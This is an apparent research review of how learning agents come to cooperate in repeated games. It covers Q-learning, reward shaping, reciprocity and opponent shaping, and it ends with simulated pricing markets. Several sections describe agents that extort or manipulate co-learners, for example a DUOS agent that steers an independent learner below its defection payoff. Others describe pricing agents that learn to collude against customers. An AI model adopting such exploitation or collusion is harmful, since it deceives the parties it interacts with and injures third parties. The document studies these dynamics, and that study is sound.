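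Starting values and exploration can produce cooperation even where it is a mistake. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) analyses the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating costs the agent c and gives the co-player b. If the agents play without memory, defection is always the best reply. Yet Q-learners that start with high enough estimates end up mostly cooperating, provided they explore at a rate ε below

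1 − √(c/b)

With b = 5 and c = 1, this limit is about 0.55.

This happens because an agent updates its estimate of an action's value only when it takes that action. While both agents are cooperating, they seldom try defection, so their estimate for defection rises slowly. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperation, both agents start to defect. They now update the estimate for defection almost every round, and it falls quickly because mutual defection yields no reward. They soon go back to cooperating. For two agents with identical estimates, averaging these updates gives a cooperation rate of about 94% at ε = 0.1.

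These agents cannot punish a defector, and they would stop cooperating if they explored enough to learn the payoff from defecting. An observer who looked only at joint payoff would miss this and call them cooperative. For agents with one round of memory, the paper finds cooperative equilibria based on grim trigger and Pavlov, so these agents can cooperate without misjudging their payoffs.

Random starting values also bias learning. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) draws them uniformly between the lowest and highest payoffs, with estimates scaled to represent average payoff per round. In the 5/3/1/0 game, four-fifths of such values would be above 1, the value of permanent mutual defection, which would encourage agents to try cooperation.

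Findings on exploration appear to conflict. Sandholm and Crites had more success with longer exploration, while the Q-learners in the Pavlov study failed to cooperate when they explored 20% of the time. *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation* (2026) finds that cooperation is most vulnerable at intermediate exploration rates in a spatial model where agents have reputations. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) reports a benefit from exploration in games whose state changes in response to the players' actions. Timing probably explains part of the difference, because early exploration helps agents discover cooperation but continued exploration disrupts it.

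Which agents perform better can also depend on whether a study measures final behaviour or total reward. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) varied how quickly exploration faded in an iterated prisoner's dilemma. At one setting the agents did not settle on a single equilibrium, but after a million rounds they had collected about 17% more reward than agents that converged slowly to the best outcome.

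Information about the co-player can also help or hurt cooperation. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 deep Q-learning agents that could choose whom to play. Each agent saw its co-player's last 1, 5 or 10 moves. In half the settings, it also saw a number identifying the co-player.

When agents saw only one past move, adding identity cut mutual cooperation from a much higher level to below 30% of interactions. When they saw 5 or 10 past moves, mutual cooperation was above 50% even with identity, and no longer differed clearly from the settings without it. These figures are averages over 20 runs of 200,000 rounds.

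Son and colleagues attribute this to how much each side has to learn. An agent that sees identities can learn a separate response to each co-player. A defector only needs to learn how to exploit the partner it has chosen. Cooperators are popular partners, so each one meets many defectors and has to learn to retaliate against each separately. With longer histories, a cooperator can respond to a pattern of behaviour instead of learning a response to each defector.

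When identity was hidden, longer histories slowed the spread of cooperation, though it reached a similar level. It spread more slowly because defectors could use the extra moves to tell unconditional cooperators from agents that retaliate, and choose the unconditional cooperators as victims. Defectors could not tell them apart from a single past move.

In a separate experiment, Son and colleagues assigned co-players at random from each agent's neighbours in a network. Denser networks led to more mutual defection. An agent with many neighbours is less likely to meet the same kind of co-player again soon, which weakens the incentive to cooperate, much as a lower discount factor does.

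### Changing the reward

A developer who wants cooperation can change the rewards the agents train on. The table shows how four such methods alter an agent's reward in the 5/3/1/0 game. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formulas for all except shared reward, which is the sum of both payoffs.

| Method | Both cooperate | Only the agent defects | Only the agent cooperates | Both defect |
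|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Inequity aversion | 3 | 2.5 | −5 | 1 |
| Shared reward | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Tokens worth 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| DRIVE | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 |

Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when the agents receive unequal payoffs, so each agent must observe the other's reward. The table uses a weight of 0.5 for being ahead and 1 for being behind. Defecting against a cooperator no longer gives a higher reward than cooperating, but cooperating with a defector gives a lower reward than before. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

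This method depends heavily on the weights. Altmann and colleagues report that it failed in their prisoner's dilemma, but they set the weight for being ahead to 0.05. Their formula requires a weight above one third to remove the gain from defecting against a cooperator, so the failure is weak evidence about how the method would perform with better-chosen weights.

Agents that share a reward no longer face a dilemma, but they can still fail to learn to cooperate. Morri and colleagues tested QMIX, an algorithm that trains agents on their combined reward. The agents missed the best joint outcome in the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and a third matrix game.

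Agents can also reward each other for cooperating. In the token scheme that Altmann and colleagues analyse, the token must be worth at least 1 in the 5/3/1/0 game. If all payoffs were ten times larger, a token of 1 would be far too small, since an agent would receive 49 for defecting against a cooperator and 32 for cooperating.

Their own method, DRIVE, adjusts the payment automatically. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours, and each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. Suppose a defector reports 5 to a co-player that has averaged 0. The reply is −5, which reduces the defector's reward to 0 and raises the co-player's to 5. In tests on four games where payoffs grew, shrank or fluctuated during training, DRIVE maintained cooperation apart from brief dips when payoffs came close to zero, while the token scheme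 usually broke down.

DRIVE relies on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no lasting advantage by staying silent, but they acknowledge that false replies could penalise cooperators and that mutual defection becomes possible again if nobody takes part. DRIVE changes the rewards used in training, so a defector still gets its original payoff of 5 unless the agents also transfer real payoffs. If competing developers control the agents, one developer could leave its own agent out of the exchange and exploit agents that had learned to cooperate.

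How easily a defector can exploit those agents depends on the method and on whether they are still learning. An agent with a shared reward would keep cooperating with a defector, whereas an inequity-averse agent would defect in return. A DRIVE agent would also learn to defect against a defector outside the exchange, but a frozen policy, one used with learning switched off, could not adapt.

### Building in reciprocity

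Another approach leaves the rewards unchanged and makes cooperation conditional on the co-player's behaviour. In a general design for this, the parties agree on a welfare function, which combines their expected payoffs into a single number, and find the pair of policies that maximises it. Each agent follows its policy from that pair unless a switching rule detects signs in its observations that the co-player has defected, in which case it changes to a punishment policy.

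Grim trigger is a simple example, with the sum of payoffs as the welfare function. It works only if agents detect defections reliably, because a single false alarm would end cooperation for good. This is a reason to prefer milder punishments. The agents also need to agree on the welfare function. If one maximises the total payoff and the other maximises the payoff of the worse-off agent, each may see the other's policy as a defection and punish it.

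Lerer and Peysakhovich applied this idea to games with many moves in 2017. As Morri and colleagues describe the method, the agent first learns cooperative and defecting policies for both players, which requires access to both players' rewards. During play, it switches from cooperating to defecting when the co-player's actions depart from the cooperative policy, so it must also see those actions. In a related method by Lerer and Peysakhovich, the agent monitors only its own rewards and switches when they fall too far below what cooperation should bring. This works when the co-player's actions are hidden, but the agent may mistake bad luck for defection.

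Morri and colleagues' method, reciprocal Q-augmentation, aims to do without the co-player's rewards. The agent learns to predict the co-player's response b to each of its own actions a. It then estimates the co-player's payoff by using its own value function with the roles reversed:

Cooperative value = Q(s, a, b) + w Q(s, b, a)

Here Q(s, a, b) is the value to the agent of playing a while the co-player plays b, and w is the weight on the co-player's estimated payoff. If w = 1, the agent expects the co-player to cooperate, and only the immediate payoffs from the 5/3/1/0 game count, then cooperating scores 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting scores 5 + 0 = 5, so the agent cooperates. The version that trains the punishment policy replaces the plus sign with a minus, which gives 3 − 3 = 0 for cooperating and 5 − 0 = 5 for defecting.

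The role reversal assumes that both players have the same actions and that their payoffs follow the same order, though the amounts may differ. The agent must also see the full state of the game and the co-player's actions. Morri and colleagues say that the agent needs no access to the co-player's policy, but that policy appears in their formula for updating the agent's own, so this claim needs clarification.

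The cooperative policy alone is easy to exploit. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, it averaged 0.7 a round against a PPO agent, which averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore added a switching rule. The agent keeps a running total of how far the value of the co-player's actions falls short of what it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the total passes a threshold, the agent punishes the co-player for a fixed number of steps, resets the total and returns to cooperation.

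With this rule, the pair's joint payoff rose to 5.99 out of 6, compared with 2 for two PPO agents. The result was the same whether the reciprocal agent had trained beforehand or learned alongside its co-player. The version trained beforehand gives better evidence against exploitability, because PPO could search throughout its training for a profitable way to defect against fixed policies and still ended up cooperating. A different learner might find a profitable way to defect that PPO missed.

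Punishment was less useful in CleanUp-Lite, a small grid game in which apples stop growing unless an agent cleans a river, which earns no reward. Agents can also temporarily disable each other. Two PPO agents reached an average joint reward of 14. Pairing PPO with the switching agent raised this to 16, and pairing it with the purely cooperative agent raised it to 18. The differences are small relative to the variation across five runs, but they suggest that retaliation helps less when the main difficulty is dividing the work.

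Morri and colleagues limited their method to two players, so the agent always knows who defected. In a larger group, it would also have to work out whom to punish, and its punishment might harm agents that had cooperated.

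## Agents that take account of the other side's learning

Independent learners ignore how their co-players learn. An agent that can predict how its co-player's policy will change in response to its own can try to steer that change. Researchers call this opponent shaping, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines as acting to manipulate the co-player's learning dynamics. Some shaping agents bring both sides close to full cooperation, while others leave their co-player worse off than permanent mutual defection would.

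### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced opponent shaping with an algorithm known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the agent's and the co-player's policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected discounted payoffs, which both depend on both policies. An independent learner moves θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead evaluates its payoff after the co-player's next learning step, Δθ₂. For small steps this is approximately

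V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁

where ∇₂V₁ is the rate at which the agent's payoff changes with the co-player's parameters. LOLA treats the co-player as an independent learner with step size η, so

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂

The agent's policy affects this step, because what pays for the co-player depends on how the agent treats it. Differentiating with respect to θ₁, and counting only its effect on Δθ₂ in the second term, gives the LOLA update, with δ as the agent's own step size:

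change in θ₁ = δ [ ∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂ ]

The first term is the ordinary gradient. In the second, ∇₁∇₂V₂ is a matrix of second derivatives that describes how changes in the agent's policy would change the co-player's learning update, and ∇₂V₁ weights each of those changes by how much it would help or hurt the agent.

In a simple example the two terms pull in opposite directions. Take average payoffs over many rounds of the 5/3/1/0 game. The co-player cooperates with probability q in every round, whatever happened before. The agent defects after a defection and cooperates with probability r after a cooperation, so it cooperates in a fraction qr of rounds. The average payoffs are

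V₁ = 1 + 4q − qr − q²r

V₂ = 1 + 4qr − q − q²r

Suppose q and r are both 0.5. With q fixed, raising r lowers the agent's payoff at a rate of 0.75, so an independent learner would reduce r. Once r falls below a third, the co-player gains by cooperating less, and both players move towards mutual defection. A LOLA agent also counts the effect of r on the co-player's learning. The co-player's gradient, 4r − 1 − 2qr, rises by 3 for each unit of r, and each unit of q raises the agent's payoff by 3, so this effect adds 9η to the agent's gradient, where η is the co-player's learning rate. If η is above 0.75/9, or about 0.083, the agent raises r and moves towards tit-for-tat out of self-interest. If η is lower, it still moves towards defection.

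Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, a discount factor of 0.96 and one round of memory. Over 50 runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to permanent mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly with policies that resembled tit-for-tat. LOLA agents also settled on the mixed equilibrium of the heads-or-tails game, which independent learners did not. This is consistent with Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem, which covers only uncoupled learners, because a LOLA agent uses its co-player's payoffs to calculate ∇₂V₂.

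A LOLA agent needs access to its co-player's parameters, payoffs and learning rule, and must calculate or estimate second derivatives. When the agents estimated the derivatives from sampled play, their average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma fell to −1.17.

The Coin Game is a harder test. A red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. Each earns 1 for any coin it takes but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. Independent learners ignored colour, which would make 50% of the coins they took their own colour. For LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters, the share was about 80%, but it fell to about 60% when they had to infer the parameters from each other's behaviour.

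### When both sides look ahead

LOLA's derivation assumes that the co-player is an independent learner, so when both agents use LOLA, each has a wrong model of the other. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt to the other's shaping. LOLA agents can therefore move away from outcomes that should be stable.

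A simplification in the derivation contributes to the problem. The product Δθ₂ · ∇₂V₁ depends on θ₁ through both factors, but Foerster and colleagues kept only the dependence through Δθ₂. The term they dropped makes the agent adapt to the co-player's anticipated update. In the example above, this term equals −η, so the agent's full gradient would be −0.75 + 8η. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) argues that stable learning depends on keeping both terms.

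An agent could instead assume that its co-player uses LOLA, but this assumption is wrong if the co-player makes the same assumption about the agent, and the same problem arises with each further level of reasoning. Foerster and colleagues tested such an agent and found no gain. It averaged a reward of −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA agent, whereas LOLA averaged −1.04 against itself.

In the same experiments, self-interested developers would have preferred LOLA to independent learning, whichever the opponent used. Against an independent learner, LOLA averaged −1.28 and another independent learner averaged −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, LOLA averaged −1.04 and an independent learner averaged −1.54. Foerster and colleagues tested only exploiters that follow gradients, and they expected a wider search to find ways to exploit LOLA unless LOLA is itself an equilibrium among learning rules.

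### Shaping over many updates

One learning step is a short horizon, because an agent may need to give up payoff for many updates before its co-player's behaviour changes. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) addresses this with M-FOS, a method that treats the whole learning process as a second game, the meta-game. Each move in the meta-game is the agent's choice of policy for the next episode of the underlying game. The state is both players' current policies, or a record of recent play if that is informative enough. The reward is the agent's payoff in the episode. The co-player then updates its policy, which changes the state for the next move.

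An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train on this meta-game and learn to give up reward early to gain more later. It needs no second derivatives and no formula for the co-player's learning rule, but it must train on many complete learning runs by co-players.

What M-FOS learns depends on those co-players. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), an agent trained against independent learners commonly exploits them, while two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, obtained both results when they re-implemented the method for the 5/3/1/0 game. Their agent trained against independent learners averaged 3.88 per round against such a learner, which averaged 1.08. Two agents trained to shape each other averaged 2.99 each.

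Lee and colleagues also paired the exploitative version with SHAPER, a simpler descendant of M-FOS that had likewise trained only against independent learners. The two averaged payoffs of 1.42 and 1.35, not far above the payoff from mutual defection. Both had learned to profit from co-players that give way, but neither gave way to the other.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, showed how to do shaping with an ordinary policy-gradient update. They use each player's advantage, which measures how much better an action is for that player than its expected payoff in that state. They assume that the co-player's probability of taking an action rises exponentially with the action's value to the co-player. An agent can therefore change how often the co-player takes an action by changing that value.

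From this assumption and an approximation, they derive a modified advantage A\* that the agent uses in place of its own advantage A₁:

A\*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ [ Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k) ] A₂(t)

The sum runs over all rounds k before the current round t. The first term, A₁(t), is what the agent gains from its current move. The bracket measures how well the interaction has gone for the agent so far, with recent rounds counting most. A₂(t) is what the co-player gains from the current round, and β sets the strength of the shaping term.

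Suppose that β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and the agent is considering a move that lowers its own return by 0.5 and raises the co-player's by 1. If the agent's advantage was 1 in each of the last two rounds, the bracket is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, and A\* is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.71, or about 1.04. The agent becomes more likely to help, despite the immediate loss. If its advantage was −1 in both rounds, A\* is about −2.04 and the agent becomes less likely to help. The rule rewards the agent for helping a co-player that has treated it well and for hurting one that has treated it badly. In the prisoner's dilemma, it produced policies close to tit-for-tat.

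Duque and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how the co-player's policy is parameterised, LOLA's second-order term is also built from products of the two players' advantages. They also prove that the extra term in their formula vanishes at any Nash equilibrium. This keeps good equilibria stable, but it also means the term can't move agents away from permanent mutual defection once they reach it.

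The method scales better than LOLA. With several co-players, the agent adds one shaping term for each, as in the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026). Researchers have since applied the method to language models. Duque and colleagues tested it in Commons Harvest, a seven-player game in which apples stop regrowing once a patch is empty. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two exploiters. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and a specially trained exploiter scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63 and the best alternative averaged 0.94. The copies' score comes from the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may score lower.

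Estimating A₂ requires the co-player's rewards during training. The prisoner's dilemma result is also in some doubt. Lee and colleagues found no released code for that experiment, so they rebuilt the method on related software and failed to reproduce the policy in any of six runs. Errors in their version could explain the failure, but the result needs independent confirmation.

### Extortion

Shaping can lead to an unequal division. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that fix a relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the co-player does. They called some of these policies extortionate. Under the one in the table, any gain the agent makes over mutual defection, which pays each player 1 in the 5/3/1/0 game, is three times the co-player's gain.

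| Last round | Agent cooperates with probability | Change from its last move | Agent's gain over 1 | Co-player's gain over 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the co-player defected | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 | 4 |
| Only the agent defected | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 | −1 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column is the agent's new probability of cooperating minus its previous move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. In each row, this equals the agent's gain minus three times the co-player's gain, all divided by 26. After mutual cooperation, for instance, both gain 2, so the result is (2 − 3 × 2)/26 = −4/26. Over a long game these changes must average zero, because the agent's rate of cooperation can't keep rising or falling. The agent's average gain must therefore be three times the co-player's.

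Against a co-player that always cooperates, the agent defects in 4 of every 11 rounds. The agent averages 41/11 (about 3.73) and the co-player averages 21/11 (about 1.91). A co-player that cooperates at random half the time gets about 1.52, and one that always defects gets 1. Full cooperation is therefore the co-player's best reply, and a learner that keeps raising its own payoff will tend to move towards it. The agent cannot influence a co-player that refuses to adapt in this way, because permanent defection gives both players 1.

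If the factor of three becomes one, the same construction can produce tit-for-tat, which gives both players the same average payoff.

Two extortioners with fixed policies end up defecting permanently, because each player's gain would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. They can cooperate only if at least one of them changes its policy.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

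*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) builds on an explanation that Alexander Meulemans and colleagues proposed in 2025. An agent that takes account of its co-player's learning discovers that extorting independent learners earns more reward than defecting against them. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other to cooperate more, and they end up cooperating if both keep learning. Training therefore needs independent learners, against which an agent learns to extort, and other agents that take account of learning, which turn extortion into mutual cooperation.

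Earlier methods designed some agents to update their policies quickly and others to learn, more slowly, how to shape the fast learners. Weis and colleagues argue that a single sequence model can fill both roles. Such a model acts on the whole record of an episode, so it can adapt to its co-player without any change to its weights, an ability known as in-context learning. This fast adaptation allows other agents to shape it. Training also changes its weights slowly over many episodes, which allows it to discover how to shape others.

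They tested this in a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −1. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy. The fixed policy had five cooperation probabilities drawn uniformly at random, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the last round. The agents were not told which kind of co-player they faced.

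Weis and colleagues used A2C, a standard policy-gradient method for independent learners, and their own method, predictive policy improvement (PPI). PPI trains a network to predict the actions, observations and rewards in an episode. The agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action, shifts its choices towards the action with the higher simulated payoff, and retrains the network on the resulting games. They repeated the experiments with ten random seeds, and the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms.

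To find out why, they separated the process into stages. First they trained a PPI agent against the random fixed policies alone. It learned to identify the kind of policy it faced and switch to the best reply within the episode. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by getting it to adapt towards cooperation and then taking the larger share of the payoff.

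Finally, they took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. Within each episode, each agent's behaviour induced the other to cooperate more. The weight updates then reinforced this change, and cooperation increased from one episode to the next. This final stage distinguishes these agents from two fixed extortioners and from the M-FOS and SHAPER agents, whose training had ended before they met.

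Two changes to the full experiment each led to mutual defection. In the first, Weis and colleagues told the agents who their co-player was, by giving them the five probabilities that define a fixed policy or a marker showing that the co-player was another learner. An agent with this information can learn a separate response to other learners and doesn't need to work out its co-player's policy during play. If it doesn't adapt during play, its co-player can't shape it within the episode. Revealing the co-player's identity also reduced cooperation in some of Son and colleagues' experiments, though they explained it differently.

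In the second change, the agents trained only against another learner. This test is harder to interpret for PPI because the researchers also replaced the games used for its initial training with random sequences of actions. The identity test is stronger evidence for the proposed mechanism. Agents in that test still met the same fixed policies, so varied co-players alone can't explain the cooperation.

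The staged results for A2C were less stable. An A2C agent earned about 1.25 per round by extorting a frozen A2C agent, compared with about 0.9 for the PPI extortioner and 1 for mutual cooperation. When two A2C extortioners trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later returned to mutual defection.

### Whether this path scales

Weis and colleagues describe their approach as a scalable path to cooperation. They reason that large language models already learn in context and train on varied data, so the necessary conditions may arise without special algorithms. Unlike LOLA, the approach also doesn't need second derivatives or the co-player's parameters. These are good reasons to try it at a larger scale, but the experiments used only one game, with two players and two actions, and recurrent networks with only 128 hidden units.

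Some of the conditions may not hold at larger scale. Every episode ends after 100 rounds, which Weis and colleagues say approximates an endless game for the small networks they used. A more capable agent could learn when the game ends, and cooperation could then unravel backwards from the last round. The experiments don't test whether the mechanism would still work in that case.

The training partners also cover an unusually complete range of policies, because five probabilities describe every policy with one round of memory and can be sampled at random. Negotiation and trade have no comparable list of possible policies, so a developer would have to decide which co-players count as diverse. The identity test also points to a problem for agents in real use, which will often know which company or model they are dealing with. If that knowledge lets them treat other learners as a separate case,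 the pressure to cooperate could disappear.

Some evidence also conflicts with the earlier work. Lee and colleagues rebuilt Meulemans and colleagues' method from the published description because no code was available. Their version reproduced the experiment in which an agent shapes independent learners, but not the one with a mixed population, which is the closest precedent for Weis and colleagues' main result. The reconstruction may be faulty here too, and Weis and colleagues used a different design. But nobody has yet shown that mixed training produces cooperation reliably across games and implementations.

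### Discovering the learning rule itself

Researchers derived the LOLA and Advantage Alignment update rules by hand. Lee and colleagues instead searched for a rule automatically. In their method, DUOS, a small policy network plays the game and a second network serves as its update rule. After each 20-round match, the second network takes the agent's own payoff table and its record of the match as input, and adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating in each state. In use, it has no access to the co-player's parameters, payoffs or learning rule.

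The search rewards rules that earn a high payoff over a lifetime of 100 matches, where each lifetime starts from a random policy. In the first stage, 40% of the weight goes to lifetimes against independent learners, 40% to those against a copy of the agent, and the rest to those against co-players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. A second stage adds exploiters trained specifically against the current rule.

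In the 5/3/1/0 game, the DUOS agent learned to treat different co-players differently. When it played an independent learner, the learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds by the end of 50 matches, and the DUOS agent in only 16.4%. When two DUOS agents played each other, both cooperated in 93.4% of rounds overall and 99.8% at the end. Agents from separate training runs also came to cooperate with each other.

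To test whether the DUOS agent was shaping its co-player, Lee and colleagues froze the agent's policy after the first match. The co-player, an independent learner, then cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its cooperation depended on the way the DUOS agent kept changing its policy.

When the agent met a copy of itself in training, Lee and colleagues scored both agents on the average of their two payoffs. This shared reward makes mutual cooperation the best outcome by design, so cooperation between copies is less surprising than it looks. The result shows that an agent following one rule can exploit independent learners and cooperate with copies of itself without being told which it faces, but it doesn't show that self-interest alone would lead copies to cooperate.

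In a prisoner's dilemma tournament against eight other methods, DUOS had the highest average score, 2.18 per round, although it earned less than its co-player in six of the eight pairings. It came third of five in the Coin Game, where the rule it learned was almost identical to a plain policy-gradient update and showed no sign of shaping. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the restricted form of the Coin Game rule, which could only scale an ordinary learning step up or down.

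Shaping agents fared worse in hawk-dove, where backing down earned 1 and mutual aggression earned 0. DUOS, using the rule it had learned in the prisoner's dilemma, averaged 0.07 against SHAPER, which averaged 0.27. Both would have earned more by backing down. In the full hawk-dove tournament, the independent learner finished ahead of SHAPER, M-FOS and DUOS because it backed down against aggressive co-players and earned close to 1 against each.

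### Shaping a co-player that can't shape back

Steering another learner can be a way of cooperating with it. Tit-for-tat, for example, changes a learner's behaviour by rewarding cooperation, and both sides gain. When only one side can shape the other's learning, the shaper's payoff doesn't show whether the co-player gained, so researchers have to compare the co-player's payoff with what it would have received under mutual defection.

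| Shaper and co-player | Shaper's average | Co-player's average | Both defect | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA and an independent learner | −1.28 | −1.54 | −2 | −1 |
| Press and Dyson's extortioner and a full cooperator | 3.73 | 1.91 | 1 | 3 |
| M-FOS and an independent learner | 3.88 | 1.08 | 1 | 3 |
| DUOS and an independent learner | 3.96 | 0.90 | 1 | 3 |

LOLA's co-player gained from being shaped, though less than LOLA did. Press and Dyson's extortioner also leaves its co-player better off than mutual defection would. It doesn't rely on deception, since a co-player that knew the full policy, and knew it would never change, would still do best to cooperate. The split is unfair because only the extortioner has committed to a policy, much as in a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

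The DUOS agent's behavior was worse, because its co-player averaged less than the 1 per round that it could have secured by always defecting. At the cooperation rates reached by the end, the co-player was earning only about 0.6. This is possible because an independent learner improves its reply to the policy it has just seen, but the DUOS agent then moves to a different one, so the learner keeps cooperating in response to incentives that have already changed. "Manipulation" is a reasonable word for this, since the strategy works only because the learner wrongly treats the DUOS agent's policy as fixed.

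The size of the effect may depend on the learner being exploited. The independent learner in Lee and colleagues' tournament took larger learning steps than any in DUOS's training, and one that took smaller steps might be harder to steer. A learner that compared its long-run average payoff with the payoff from permanent defection could also detect the loss and stop cooperating.

An agent that still adapts in context is similarly vulnerable even after its weights stop changing. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, another learner could train against frozen agents of this kind until it found a way to extort them. Those agents had practised only against fixed policies. The agents that had learned to cooperate with other learners might resist better, but the experiments didn't test them against a newly trained exploiter.

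## Simulated markets and the test for real retaliation

Pricing is the most closely studied case of learned cooperation, and here cooperation harms customers. Many economists call high prices collusion only if rewards and punishments sustain them, so that a firm that undercuts its rival ends up worse off. Prices could also stay high because neither firm has discovered that undercutting is profitable. Customers are harmed either way, but a regulator needs to know the cause to choose a remedy.

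### Two firms and fifteen prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built the simulation that many later studies use. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. In each round they set prices simultaneously, and customers buy one of the products or nothing. Firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

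where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and it earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The competitive price, at which neither firm can raise its current profit by changing its price alone, is about 1.47. The monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, is about 1.93.

| Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.66 | 1.93 | 0.412 | 0.200 |

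The last row shows the most profitable way to undercut a rival that charges the monopoly price. By the same calculation as in the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price if γ is at least (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4. Calvano and colleagues set γ to 0.95.

Each firm was an independent Q-learner choosing among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Its state was both firms' prices in the previous round, so its table had 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 values. The firms began by choosing at random and explored less over time. Training stopped once neither firm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds, which typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds or more.

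Over 1,000 runs of the main experiment, the firms gained on average 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. With three firms the figure was 64%, and with four it was 56%.

To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained firm to undercut the other for a single round and then let it return to its learned policy. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its own price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the deviating firm's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in over 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the firms had learned to punish undercutting with a temporary price war.

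They also trained firms without memory, which could not punish rivals, and impatient firms (γ = 0.35), which gave little weight to future punishment. The firms without memory gained little over competitive profit. For the impatient firms, the gain fell to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from rounding the competitive price up to the next available one.

### The price war also follows a price rise

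Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 trained pairs and then tested the frozen policies. Their price-based collusion index runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. The pairs averaged 0.668, or a price of about 1.78. This agrees well with the earlier profit figure, because two firms charging 1.78 earn about 87% of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring.

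The price war also replicated. After a forced undercut, the rival lowered its price in 1,013 of the 1,024 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one firm to raise its price to the monopoly level. The increase helps the rival, so a rival that punishes only undercutting would not respond by cutting its own price. But the rival did cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then recovered as before. The economists Epivent and Lambin had reported the same pattern earlier. This pattern weakens the punishment explanation but does not refute it, because a firm could punish departures from an established price in either direction.

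The recovery is also weak evidence of punishment. With learning and exploration switched off, each pair of prices determines the next. There are only 225 possible price pairs, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs of firms, every starting point led to the same price or repeating cycle of prices, so these firms would return to their usual prices after any disturbance.

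Even firms with random tables returned to their starting pattern in 70% of trials. Training raised that to 99% and cut the average time to return from 14 rounds to 5.

However, a return from every starting point can also occur when the punishment is real. Two Pavlov players, for example, always return to mutual cooperation, yet in some games neither can gain by deviating. To learn whether a price war deters undercutting, researchers have to calculate whether any deviation would raise a firm's profit.

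### Whether undercutting pays

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso first repeated the original profit calculation. On average, undercutting for one round raised a firm's immediate profit by 0.035 but reduced its discounted later profit by 0.208. Undercutting was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which supports the original result.

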